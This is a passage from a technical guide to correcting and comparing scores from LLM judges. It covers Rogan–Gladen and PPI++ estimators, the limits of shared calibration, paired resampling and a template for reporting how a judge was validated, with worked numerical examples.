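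m₁ = m / (1 + (1/p − 1) × √κ)

where m is the total number of labels and κ is the judge's error rate on incorrect outputs divided by its error rate on correct ones. The remaining labels go to incorrect outputs, and neither group may be smaller than the pilot.

If the pilot's estimates matched the true rates in the running example, κ would be 0.30 / 0.10, or 3, and the rule would call for 93 correct and 107 incorrect outputs. This would reduce the half-width from 9.6 to 9.5 points, which isn't worth much effort.

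The split between correct and incorrect outputs matters more for a more accurate system. With the same judge and a true accuracy of 90%, the expected raw score is 84%, and the rule gives a split of 150 correct and 50 incorrect outputs. The uncertainty is then ±8.0 points, compared with ±9.3 for an equal split. A plain random sample, with about 180 correct and 20 incorrect outputs, reduces it slightly further, to ±7.8. The rule is an approximation for judges with low error rates, and this judge marks 30% of incorrect outputs as correct.

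The variance formula multiplies the uncertainty in specificity by the square of the share of incorrect outputs, and the uncertainty in sensitivity by the square of the share of correct outputs. At 90% accuracy, these weights are 0.01 and 0.81. Searching for rare failures therefore improves the estimate of J a lot but improves the corrected score of a good system only a little.

The procedure is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows which outputs are incorrect until people have labelled them. It suits a team that already has a pool of labelled outputs and only needs to choose which ones to run the judge on. Writing faulty outputs to fill the quota is risky, because the judge may catch invented faults more easily than real ones.

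### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues also added 200 labels to their simulation of the running example's judge and tested the adjusted interval. It contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracy levels, whereas the interval around the raw score had almost always missed it. Their rule for allocating the labels gave shorter intervals than splitting them equally.

They then corrected GPT-4.1-mini's biased win rates for the six Chatbot Arena models. In each of 100 trials, a random 10% of the voted pairs served as the calibration set. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But those intervals spanned 18 to 27 points, which is too wide to separate models of similar strength.

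Correcting for bias can also make a ranking less accurate. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never put all six models in the right order, while the corrected ones did so in 37% of trials. But with the stronger GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the noise from a small calibration set outweighed the reduction in bias. When 40% of the pairs went to calibration, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of trials, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

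Fiedler cites a similar warning from veterinary epidemiology, where Greiner showed in 2003 that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. In the running example, the judge's errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, and for any system with a true accuracy between roughly 64% and 86%, the raw score is typically closer to the truth than the Rogan–Gladen estimate from 200 labels. This is little help to someone with only a raw score, because they can't tell whether the system is in that range.

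The method also works for ratings with more than two grades, using the larger table of error rates. In the simulation of conference papers, it estimated that 252 papers belonged in the top two categories. The true number was 250, and the judge's count was about 200. But six grades need a table of 36 entries, so a team with few labels may have to merge the rare grades first.

### Prediction-powered inference

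Rogan–Gladen uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being scored, the labels also give a direct estimate of the system's accuracy, and ignoring it wastes information. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from that estimate and uses the judge's scores to improve it.

Suppose chance had made the labelled sample slightly too easy. People call 110 of the 200 outputs correct, or 55%. The judge passes 63% of these 200 outputs but only 60% of the 2,000 that nobody labelled. The judge may be biased, but it applied the same bias to both groups, so the three-point gap suggests that the labelled outputs are better than the rest. PPI subtracts the whole gap from the human figure and estimates 52%:

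estimate = human mean + (judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's bias cancels in the subtraction. It can still be imprecise, because a poor judge adds noise to the human mean. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the adjustment by a number λ (lambda) that depends on how useful the judge is. The estimate is the human mean when λ is 0 and plain PPI when λ is 1.

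For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best λ has a simple meaning. In the running example's original table, people called 90 of the 120 outputs that the judge passed correct (75%), and 10 of the 80 that it failed (12.5%). A pass therefore raises the chance that an output is correct by 62.5 points, and a one-point gap in pass rates predicts a gap of 0.625 points in accuracy. The judge's own pass rate is also slightly uncertain, so the best value is a little lower:

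λ = [n / (n + m)] × 0.625 = (2,000 / 2,200) × 0.625 = 0.57

With the easy sample, PPI++ subtracts 0.57 of the three-point gap and estimates 53.3%.

Fiedler shows that Rogan–Gladen can be written in the same form, with λ equal to 1/J. For this judge that is 1.67, so it subtracts five points and estimates 50%. The methods therefore differ only in how strongly they adjust the human mean. The last column below gives the half-widths of approximate 95% intervals for the running example, with 200 randomly sampled labels:

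| Method | λ | Estimate from the easy sample | Half-width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 55.0% | 6.9 |
| PPI++ | 0.57 | 53.3% | 5.6 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 52.0% | 6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 50.0% | 9.6 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 50% here because the judge's errors in this sample happen to match its true error rates exactly. Over many samples, it varies more around the true score than the other estimates do, and in this example it is less precise than using the human labels alone.

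Plain PPI can also be less precise than human labels alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the judge's verdicts exceeds twice their covariance with the human labels. The judge in the running example meets this condition on a system that is right 90% of the time, where plain PPI gives ±5.0 points, human labels alone ±4.2 and PPI++ ±3.7. With enough data, PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone, but this guarantee is weaker with few labels because λ is itself an estimate.

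PPI++ also works with mean ratings in place of pass rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found that a single λ isn't always enough for mean ratings. If human ratings rise more between judge grades 2 and 3 than between grades 1 and 2, estimating the average human rating separately for each judge grade gives narrower intervals than a single λ does.

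### How many labels a judge is worth

In the running example, PPI++ with 200 human labels and 2,000 judge verdicts is about as precise as 303 human labels with no judge, so the verdicts add as much precision as about 100 more human labels would. With the same 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts, PPI++ would be only as precise as 320 human labels with no judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no cleverer method can do better on the same terms. For pass-or-fail scores and randomly sampled labels, no unbiased estimator beats PPI++ with the best λ, and a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

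1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.375, which gives 1.6.

The paper's best-known result is a limit on judges that are no more accurate than the system they grade. If the judge agrees with people on at least half the outputs, but no more often than the system is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels, however many outputs it grades.

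The running example's judge shows why. On 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 90% of the time, it wrongly fails 90 correct outputs and rightly fails 70 incorrect ones. When it objects to an output, it is more often wrong than right, so its objections say little about the system. The same judge becomes less useful as the system improves:

| True accuracy | Judge's agreement with people | Most that 200 labels can be worth with this judge |
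|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | about 320 labels |
| 75% | 85% | about 310 labels |
| 90% | 88% | about 260 labels |
| 95% | 89% | about 240 labels |

Agreement rises down the table while the judge becomes less useful. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any level of agreement below 100% without reducing the number of human labels needed. If a system is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of outputs at random, the judge's verdicts match the correct labels on 90.5% of outputs and the raw score is unbiased, but the verdicts give no information about which outputs are right.

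In practice the savings were smaller than the limit. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the largest possible gain stayed below a factor of two for every model except Llama-2-7B, which was far weaker than its judges. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the largest possible gain was close to two for some models but always below it. Those judges date from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the systems they grade, and the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's.

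The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task, for example because the judge has a reference solution. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many errors as the system could multiply the effective number of labels by up to four. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of its yes-or-no verdict also helped on MMLU, although the gain stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models.

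Even a modest factor can be valuable when labels are slow to collect. Estimating an accuracy near 50% to within three points takes about 1,070 human labels alone, or about 670 combined with a very large number of verdicts from the running example's judge. At an hour per label, which is less than experts needed for each comparison in *GDPval*, the judge saves about 400 hours, but the team still needs the other 670 labels.

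### Why Lee and Chen reach different conclusions

Chen and colleagues proved that, with large samples, Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ has a variance no larger than either. For pass-or-fail scores, PPI++ is as precise as maximum likelihood, which fits the accuracy and both error rates to all the data at once. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

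They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen, whose intervals ruled out almost nothing. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each pair of models had fewer than 50 labels. A simple interval from the human labels alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have contributed very little.

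Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. It doesn't require the calibration set to have the same share of correct outputs as the outputs being scored. Suppose the calibration set in the running example came from an easier batch, where 75% of outputs were correct, while the new batch is 50% correct. The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, so it passes 75% of the old batch and 60% of the new one:

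| Method | Estimate for the new batch (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 75% |
| PPI++ | 67% |
| Plain PPI | 60% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% |

The other methods start from the old batch's accuracy and adjust too little. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that held the test accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased across that range.

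Both groups are right about the situations they studied. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being scored, and they leave cases where the two sets differ to future work. Lee and colleagues allow the mix of correct and incorrect outputs to differ between the two sets but assume that the judge's error rates are the same in both.

The second assumption often fails. A batch with fewer correct outputs probably contains harder questions, and the judge may also be less accurate on those. Using one system's error rates to correct another's score is even riskier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style could change the error rates. In their conference poster, they suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly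 Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs. Both approaches require enough labels in every group.

So Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when the labels can't be a random sample of the current outputs. When a team can draw a fresh random sample, that is the better option because it requires no assumption about stable error rates and gives a narrower interval.

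### Weak judges

Dividing by J makes Rogan–Gladen unstable when the judge can barely tell good outputs from bad. Fiedler tested the methods on answers from the model Gemma 3 12B to questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key supplied the true accuracy. About a third of the questions in each subject served as the calibration set. Brackets show 95% intervals:

| Subject and judge | J | True accuracy | Raw score | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
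|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 74% | 71% (68–74) | 74% (67–81) | 74% (71–78) |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 | 33% | 72% (69–75) | 2% (0–38) | 37% (32–42) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 77% | 70% (66–74) | 58% (0–100) | 81% (76–86) |

In law, the raw score was more than twice the true accuracy, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate was near zero. In biology, the Rogan–Gladen interval covered every possible value. PPI++ remained usable because λ shrinks towards zero along with J, so the estimate falls back on the human labels. The biology calibration set had 239 questions, and human labels alone would have given an interval about as narrow as the PPI++ one, so including the judge's scores added almost nothing but did no harm.

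Lee and colleagues calculated how good a judge must be for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, which is a J of 0.71. When both are 0.90, the method is better only for systems with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of paired answers, so whether a judge is good enough also depends on the task.

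### Choosing what to report

The choice depends mainly on where the labels came from. If people labelled a random sample of the outputs being scored, PPI++ is the best default. The team should also calculate the interval from the human labels alone. If the PPI++ interval is clearly narrower, as in the running example, the corrected score is worth reporting. If the two intervals are nearly the same, the human-only score is better to publish because it is simpler and doesn't depend on the judge. The human-only score is also safer with only a few dozen labels, when the estimate of λ is unreliable. If the sample deliberately included more of some outputs, the team can still use it as long as the calculation applies the sampling weights.

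If the labels came from a different mix of outputs, Rogan–Gladen with the adjusted interval is reasonable only with evidence that the error rates still hold and J is well above zero. A small set of fresh labels can provide that evidence. Fiedler offers no cut-off for J and treats it as a warning signal, because a high value doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the fresh set is large enough to be informative by itself, the team can score the system directly from those labels.

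The team should withhold the number when neither condition holds. This happens, for example, when developers have optimised the system against the judge since people last labelled its outputs, or when the judge is weak and there is no random sample of labels. The team should also withhold the number when the interval is too wide for the decision. Suppose a system needs an accuracy of at least 58% before release. In the running example, PPI++ gives an interval of 44% to 56%, which rules out release, while Rogan–Gladen gives 40% to 60%, which includes the threshold and so doesn't settle the question. The team should choose its method before seeing the results, rather than try every method and publish the most favourable answer. If the interval from that method can't settle the question, the team needs more human labels.

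## Comparing two systems graded by the same judge

Under some conditions, a biased judge still scores the better of two systems higher, because its bias affects both. Many people therefore trust rankings even when they accept that the raw scores are biased, but two similar versions of a system often don't meet those conditions.

### When the ranking holds

The argument is correct if J is positive and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems. The raw difference is then the true difference shrunk by J:

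difference in raw scores = J × true difference

The gap keeps its sign, so with enough outputs the better system comes out ahead.

Rankings also tend to stay the same despite moderate differences in error rates when the systems differ greatly in quality. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had Claude Opus 4.8 rate simulated customer-service conversations by 25 agents, built from 14 models. They compared its ratings with a mostly automatic check of whether each agent had completed its tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by ten points or more, the judge rated the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, stricter judges lowered the pass rates, but the order of the systems was stable under every judge.

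### When error rates differ

If the judge's error rates change between an old system and a new one, the difference in raw scores gains a second term:

difference in raw scores = J × true difference + shift

Here J is the judge's value on the old system. The shift is the part of the new raw score that comes only from the changed error rates:

shift = change in sensitivity × new accuracy − change in specificity × (1 − new accuracy)

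In the running example, only the judge's specificity changed for the restyled system, from 0.70 to 0.50. Accuracy stayed at 50%, so the drop in specificity added 0.20 × 0.50, or ten points, to the raw score. This accounts for the entire rise from 60% to 70%.

The judge ranks the two systems in the wrong order whenever the shift favours the worse system and is larger than J times the true difference. If restyling had also cut accuracy from 50% to 40%, the raw score would still have risen, to 66%. Accuracy would have to fall below 25% before this judge ranked the restyled system behind the original.

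In the extreme case, a judge that grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own ranks systems in exactly the reverse order. Dorner and colleagues proved that this happens when every system gets right everything the judge gets right, and more. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions. A system that is right on those and another 5% gets a raw score of 95%, because the judge marks only the extra 5% wrong. A better system, right on those and another 10%, gets 90%.

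A judge that agrees with people on most outputs can still rank two systems in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues also showed that if a judge agrees with people on a share *r* of each system's outputs, the order is guaranteed to be right only when the true gap between the systems is above 2(1 − *r*). With 80% agreement, the gap must be more than 40 percentage points. Guaranteeing the order of two systems that are two points apart would take more than 99% agreement.

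A judge can reverse a benchmark's ranking of two systems partly because it applies a different standard. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied retail conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a shop's database. By that check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded nine points more often than GPT-4o. GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1. The shop's policy barred agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The database check ignores the rule, so the judge's standard partly differed from the benchmark's, and a developer would need to decide which standard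 matters before calling the judge wrong.

### Why shared calibration multiplies the error

Shared calibration means correcting one system's score with the judge error rates that people measured on another system's outputs. It is tempting because a team could label outputs from the first version of its system and correct the scores of every later version without new labels.

Correcting the restyled system's raw score of 70% with the judge's old error rates gives 67%. The original system's corrected score is 50%, so the correction increases the false gain from 10 points to 17. Using the judge's error rates on the restyled system would give the correct score of 50%.

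The correction divides the raw difference by J because a judge with stable error rates shrinks every true gain by that factor. With a J of 0.60, each point of raw difference becomes 1.67 points of accuracy. But the ten-point shift came from changed error rates and was not shrunk by the judge, so dividing it by 0.60 inflates the error to about 17 points. With a J of 0.30, the error would grow to about 33 points.

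When two systems share a calibration set, the specificity correction cancels, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so shared calibration can't correct a wrong ranking. Fiedler showed that more sophisticated estimators can't either. If PPI++ uses labels from another system, it is unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

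Shared calibration can still help when the true gap is large and the judge's error rates are nearly equal for the two systems, because most of the error in the raw difference is then shrinkage. When the systems' true scores are close, there is little shrinkage to correct, and the division mostly enlarges the shift caused by unequal error rates.

### The MMLU-Pro study

Fiedler's tests on MMLU-Pro also compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key again supplied the labels.

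The judges were better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's, especially in biology:

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference in J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

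For shared calibration, Fiedler used only labels for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the established system and Gemma 3 a challenger. For PPI++, each model had its own labels, but on half as many questions, so both methods used the same number of labels in total. The next table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points:

| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Shared calibration | PPI++, separate labels |
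|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

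In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges' raw scores put it well behind Qwen, with intervals that excluded zero. The main reason was that the judges' sensitivity differed between the models. Both judges passed about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and about 98% of Qwen's. Shared calibration then made the wrong result look stronger. With Mistral Large as the judge, dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33.

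PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right in biology but overstated the gap. One of its two intervals in the table misses the true value of +4.8. With twice as many labels, the estimates were still +14.2 and +13.3, and both intervals missed the true value. Fiedler treats this as a warning about weak judges, but chance in the choice of calibration questions probably contributed too. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels, and all four estimates drew their labels from the same 239 questions. If Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on those questions, all four estimates would be too high, so the three misses are closer to one chance error than to three independent ones.

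Using Rogan–Gladen with separate labels was no solution in biology. With Mistral Large, its interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

A raw difference can also be right by accident. When Mistral Large judged answers to law questions, its raw scores put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, and the true gap was 2.6. But it had overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, and the two errors happened to cancel.

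### Why a small difference in J is not enough

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that excludes zero, as in biology, is a clear warning against shared calibration, but one that includes zero is much weaker evidence that it is safe. In mathematics, both intervals included zero, yet shared calibration still produced a clear but false deficit for Gemma 3.

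The interval may be too wide to rule out a harmful difference. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval allows J to be 0.25 lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's.

Two systems can also have the same J but very different error rates. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on system A, and a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 on system B. J is 0.60 for both. If each system is right half the time, A gets a raw score of 60% and B gets 40%, and shared calibration increases this false gap from 20 points to 33. A similar problem occurred when Mistral Large graded answers to engineering questions. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but specificity was 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.80 on Qwen's, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. The true gap was 1.2 points, the raw gap was 9.3 and the gap after shared calibration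 was 20.8. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

Checking convincingly that a judge is stable across two systems takes so many labels that it removes most of the reason for sharing calibration between them. Suppose people label 200 outputs from each of two systems like the one in the running example, and half of the outputs are correct. The measured error rates would still leave the bias in the corrected difference uncertain by about 13 points either way. Using the same 400 labels to compare the systems' accuracy directly, without the judge, would give a margin of about ten points either way. Fiedler suggests that a team can share calibration in later evaluations after establishing that a judge is stable across a set of systems. That could save labels over many comparisons, but only for systems similar to the ones the team checked.

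### New versions of the same agent

Li tested whether successive versions of one system are similar enough to share calibration, using 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, most of which differed by an upgrade to the underlying model. Each agent tried to fix the same 250 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, where a project's own tests decide whether a fix works. Three judges graded the fixes for each pair, which gave 60 comparisons.

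On average, the raw difference was 3.8 points away from the difference measured by the tests. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges were weak, with median J values between 0.19 and 0.38, so noise in the measured error rates contributed to the error. But in simulations where the judge's errors didn't depend on the agent, the same correction multiplied the error by only 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. For Claude Opus 5.5, which graded most of the fixes before an outage, the correction increased the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

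The judges tended to pass more failed fixes from stronger agents. On the same issues, their false-pass rates were 21 to 26 points higher for the top half of the agents than for the bottom half. This is a serious problem when evaluating upgrades, because a better agent's mistakes may be more convincing, in which case the judge adds a false gain to the real one. For one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score changed by −0.4 points when graded by tests (interval −5.2 to 4.4). It rose by 8.0 points when graded by GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 when graded by GPT-6 Sol, with both intervals above zero.

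The tests can be wrong too. A separate model, GPT-5.5, disagreed with the test result for 23% of a sample of fixes that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had passed. It didn't disagree more often for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

No judge confidently preferred a version that the tests found to be significantly worse. The more common error, in eight of the 60 comparisons, was to report an improvement that the tests could neither confirm nor rule out.

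### Near ties

When two systems differ only slightly, a small shift in the judge's scores can reverse their order. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, the judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of the pairs whose success rates were less than ten points apart. Guessing would have been wrong half the time, so the judge still provided some information. Noise in the measured success rates accounts for part of the 31%. Averaging four judges gave exactly the same error rate, mostly because they made mistakes on the same pairs.

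Some disagreements about which system ranks first also arise because the systems have similar scores. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that on AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert labels, Claude ranked first by the experts' labels, while GPT-4o ranked first by GPT-4o-mini's labels. Li reports that the two agents were only 1.7 points apart by the experts' labels. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that five judges were split among three models for first place on MT-Bench, although four of the five gave identical rankings on another benchmark, MindEval.

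As with a single score, grading more outputs can make a false lead look more certain. Suppose two systems are both right half the time, but the judge's specificity is four points lower on one of them. That system's raw score will be about two points higher. With 500 outputs from each system, the difference would usually be within the margin of error. With 5,000, a typical confidence interval for the difference would just exclude zero.

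One precaution is to leave close pairs unranked. When Bodhwani and colleagues dropped pairs whose difference in judge scores was within sampling noise, the error rate on the remaining close pairs fell from 31% to 15%. This precaution reduces errors from noise but doesn't correct a stable bias, so a team also needs to consider how large a shift its judge's bias could plausibly produce. If the raw lead is smaller than that shift, only labels can determine the order.

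### Comparing systems on the same questions

Two systems usually fail many of the same hard questions. An interval that treats their scores as independent ignores this and will usually be too wide. Paired resampling, a form of the bootstrap, takes it into account:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original.
2. For each question drawn, keep both systems' results together.
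3. Calculate the difference between the systems on the new set.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the calculation uses a calibration set, each round must resample that set too, because the labels also add uncertainty. Fiedler used 10,000 rounds and resampled the calibration and test questions separately.

Pairing is especially valuable for human labels. If people label two systems' answers to the same 200 questions and each system is right about half the time, treating the answers as independent gives a margin of error of about ten points on the difference between the systems. In Li's coding data, the correlation between two versions' results was about 0.6, which would reduce the margin to about six points in a paired comparison.

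The judge adds little to such a comparison. Li applied PPI++ to the difference between two versions on each task. With 80 labelled tasks, the average interval was 14.2 points wide, compared with 14.9 from the labels alone. Only tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails show which is better, and these judges were poor at identifying them. A stronger judge would help more. On AgentRewardBench, PPI++ made the interval 13% narrower.

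Pairing reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. Fiedler's intervals for the raw differences in biology were paired, and they still had the wrong sign.

### Estimating judge and system effects together

Another approach is to put people's grades and judges' grades into one regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In its basic form, the model is

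score = baseline + grader effect + system effect + grader-by-system effect

The grader effect measures how lenient or strict each grader is in general. The system effect measures which system scores better on average across graders. The grader-by-system effect, which statisticians call an interaction, measures whether a grader favours a particular system. General leniency changes the systems' scores but not their order, whereas a large enough interaction can change the order.

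For ratings from 1 to 10, the regression places each output on a continuous hidden scale and estimates the cutoffs between grades, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. For pass-or-fail verdicts and paired choices, it models the log-odds. The method is Bayesian, so each effect has a range of plausible values, called a credible interval.

The paper works through five questions with a fictional researcher, Florence, and simulated data:

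- In the first case, Florence and a judge grade the same 100 answers. The regression shows that the judge is stricter. When the answers come from two systems, it also shows that system A scores higher than system B.
- To test for self-preference, she adds a judge from each system's model family. Judge A seems to favour system A, but the credible intervals partly overlap, so she would need more data.
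- With three people and three judges, she estimates an average for each group as well as an effect for each grader. Graders with few scores borrow information from the rest of their group.
- She then examines four questions with many answers each. Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agree at all. After she removes each grader's general strictness, alpha rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from different standards and not from random error.
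- For paired choices, she adds the difference in length between the two answers and finds that the judge prefers longer ones.

The interaction is essential for comparing systems. In the running example, people pass 50% of outputs from both the original and the restyled system, while the judge passes 60% and 70%. A regression without an interaction would average the two kinds of grader, so the estimated gain from restyling would be about five points with equal numbers of human and judge verdicts, and nearly ten with far more judge verdicts than human ones. Even with the interaction, the system effect is an average over people and judges, so anyone who wants to know which system people would prefer needs the model's estimate for the human graders.

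An interaction can also appear when the judge favours neither system. If two systems are right 50% and 90% of the time, the running example's judge gives them 60% and 84%, even with the same error rates on both. The gap is 40 points under human labels but 24 under the judge, and the regression records this difference as an interaction. To separate this shrinkage from a real difference in error rates, the team can analyse correct and incorrect outputs separately, which again requires human labels for both systems.

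The worked cases use simulated data, so they show how to use the method but not how large these effects are in practice. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fits a related model to GPT-4's real verdicts on MT-Bench. It finds, among other effects, a preference for the answer shown second, and adjusts the rankings without collecting more data. Such a model can adjust only for the features its designers include. If the judge misses a kind of mistake that one system makes more often, and the model has no variable for it, the regression will attribute the undeserved passes to that system's quality.

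## What to publish beside the score

Whichever method a team uses to correct or compare scores, readers can trust the result only if they know how the team checked the judge. Most of this information fits in one table, which takes little extra work to fill in if the team has already labelled a calibration set.

### A report template

The table below fills in a template for the running example. Asterisks mark values invented for illustration, including the agreement between human raters. The other values follow from the example's counts. Brackets show 95% intervals.

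| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Share of the system's outputs on this test that people would pass under the written standard |
| Corrected score | 50% (44–56), PPI++ |
| Raw score | 60% (58–62), from 2,000 outputs |
| What the intervals cover | Chance in which outputs the judge and the people graded; not repeated runs of the judge* |
| Judge | Model name and dated version* |
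| Prompt and settings | Full prompt in an appendix; temperature 0; one verdict per output* |
| Calibration set | 200 further outputs, drawn at random from the same batch |
| Human labels | Two raters per output, who did not see the judge's verdict and settled differences by discussion* |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 (0.83–0.94) |
| Specificity | 0.70 (0.60–0.78) |
| Youden's J | 0.60 (0.48–0.69) |
| Kappa, judge and final labels | 0.60 (0.49–0.71) |
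| Kappa, judge and single raters | 0.56* |
| Kappa, one rater and the other | 0.72 (0.62–0.82)* |
| Results per subgroup | Separate table* |
| Last validation | November 20, 2026* |
| Tuned against this judge? | No* |

A score can describe the particular questions in a test or all questions of that kind. *New Report*, which announces AI 800-3, a publication from the US standards agency NIST, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Fiedler notes that claiming generalized accuracy requires test questions that represent the wider set, so a team that picked its questions by hand has little basis for claiming it.

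The raw score belongs in the report even when a better estimate exists, because readers may want to repeat the correction with another method. Publishing the four counts behind the error rates, here 90, 30, 10 and 70, makes this easier and lets readers calculate sensitivity, specificity, J and kappa. If the team sampled some outputs more heavily than others, readers also need the sampling weights.

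The template has three kappas because the final labels are easier to match than a single rater's. The fair comparison is between the judge's kappa with a single rater and the kappa between the two raters. The first is 0.56 and the second is 0.72, so the judge agrees with a rater less than the other rater does.

If the answer in the last row is yes, the error rates may no longer apply, even if they are low. A team that used the judge to choose among even a few prompts should answer yes and give the number of prompts.

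Subgroup results can reveal a bias that the overall figures hide. In this invented breakdown, the counts add up to the example's totals:

| | Short outputs* | Long outputs* |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs graded only by the judge | 1,200 | 800 |
| Labelled outputs | 120 | 80 |
| Raw score | 56% | 66% |
| Corrected score | 54% (48–61) | 44% (34–53) |
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.82 (0.70–0.90) | 0.56 (0.41–0.69) |

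The judge scores long outputs ten points higher than short ones, while the corrected scores put them ten points lower. The labels are too few to establish that long outputs are worse, but enough to rule out the advantage the judge gives them. A reader would also know to distrust this judge's scores for any system that writes longer outputs.

### A one-line form

An abstract has room for only the most important entries:

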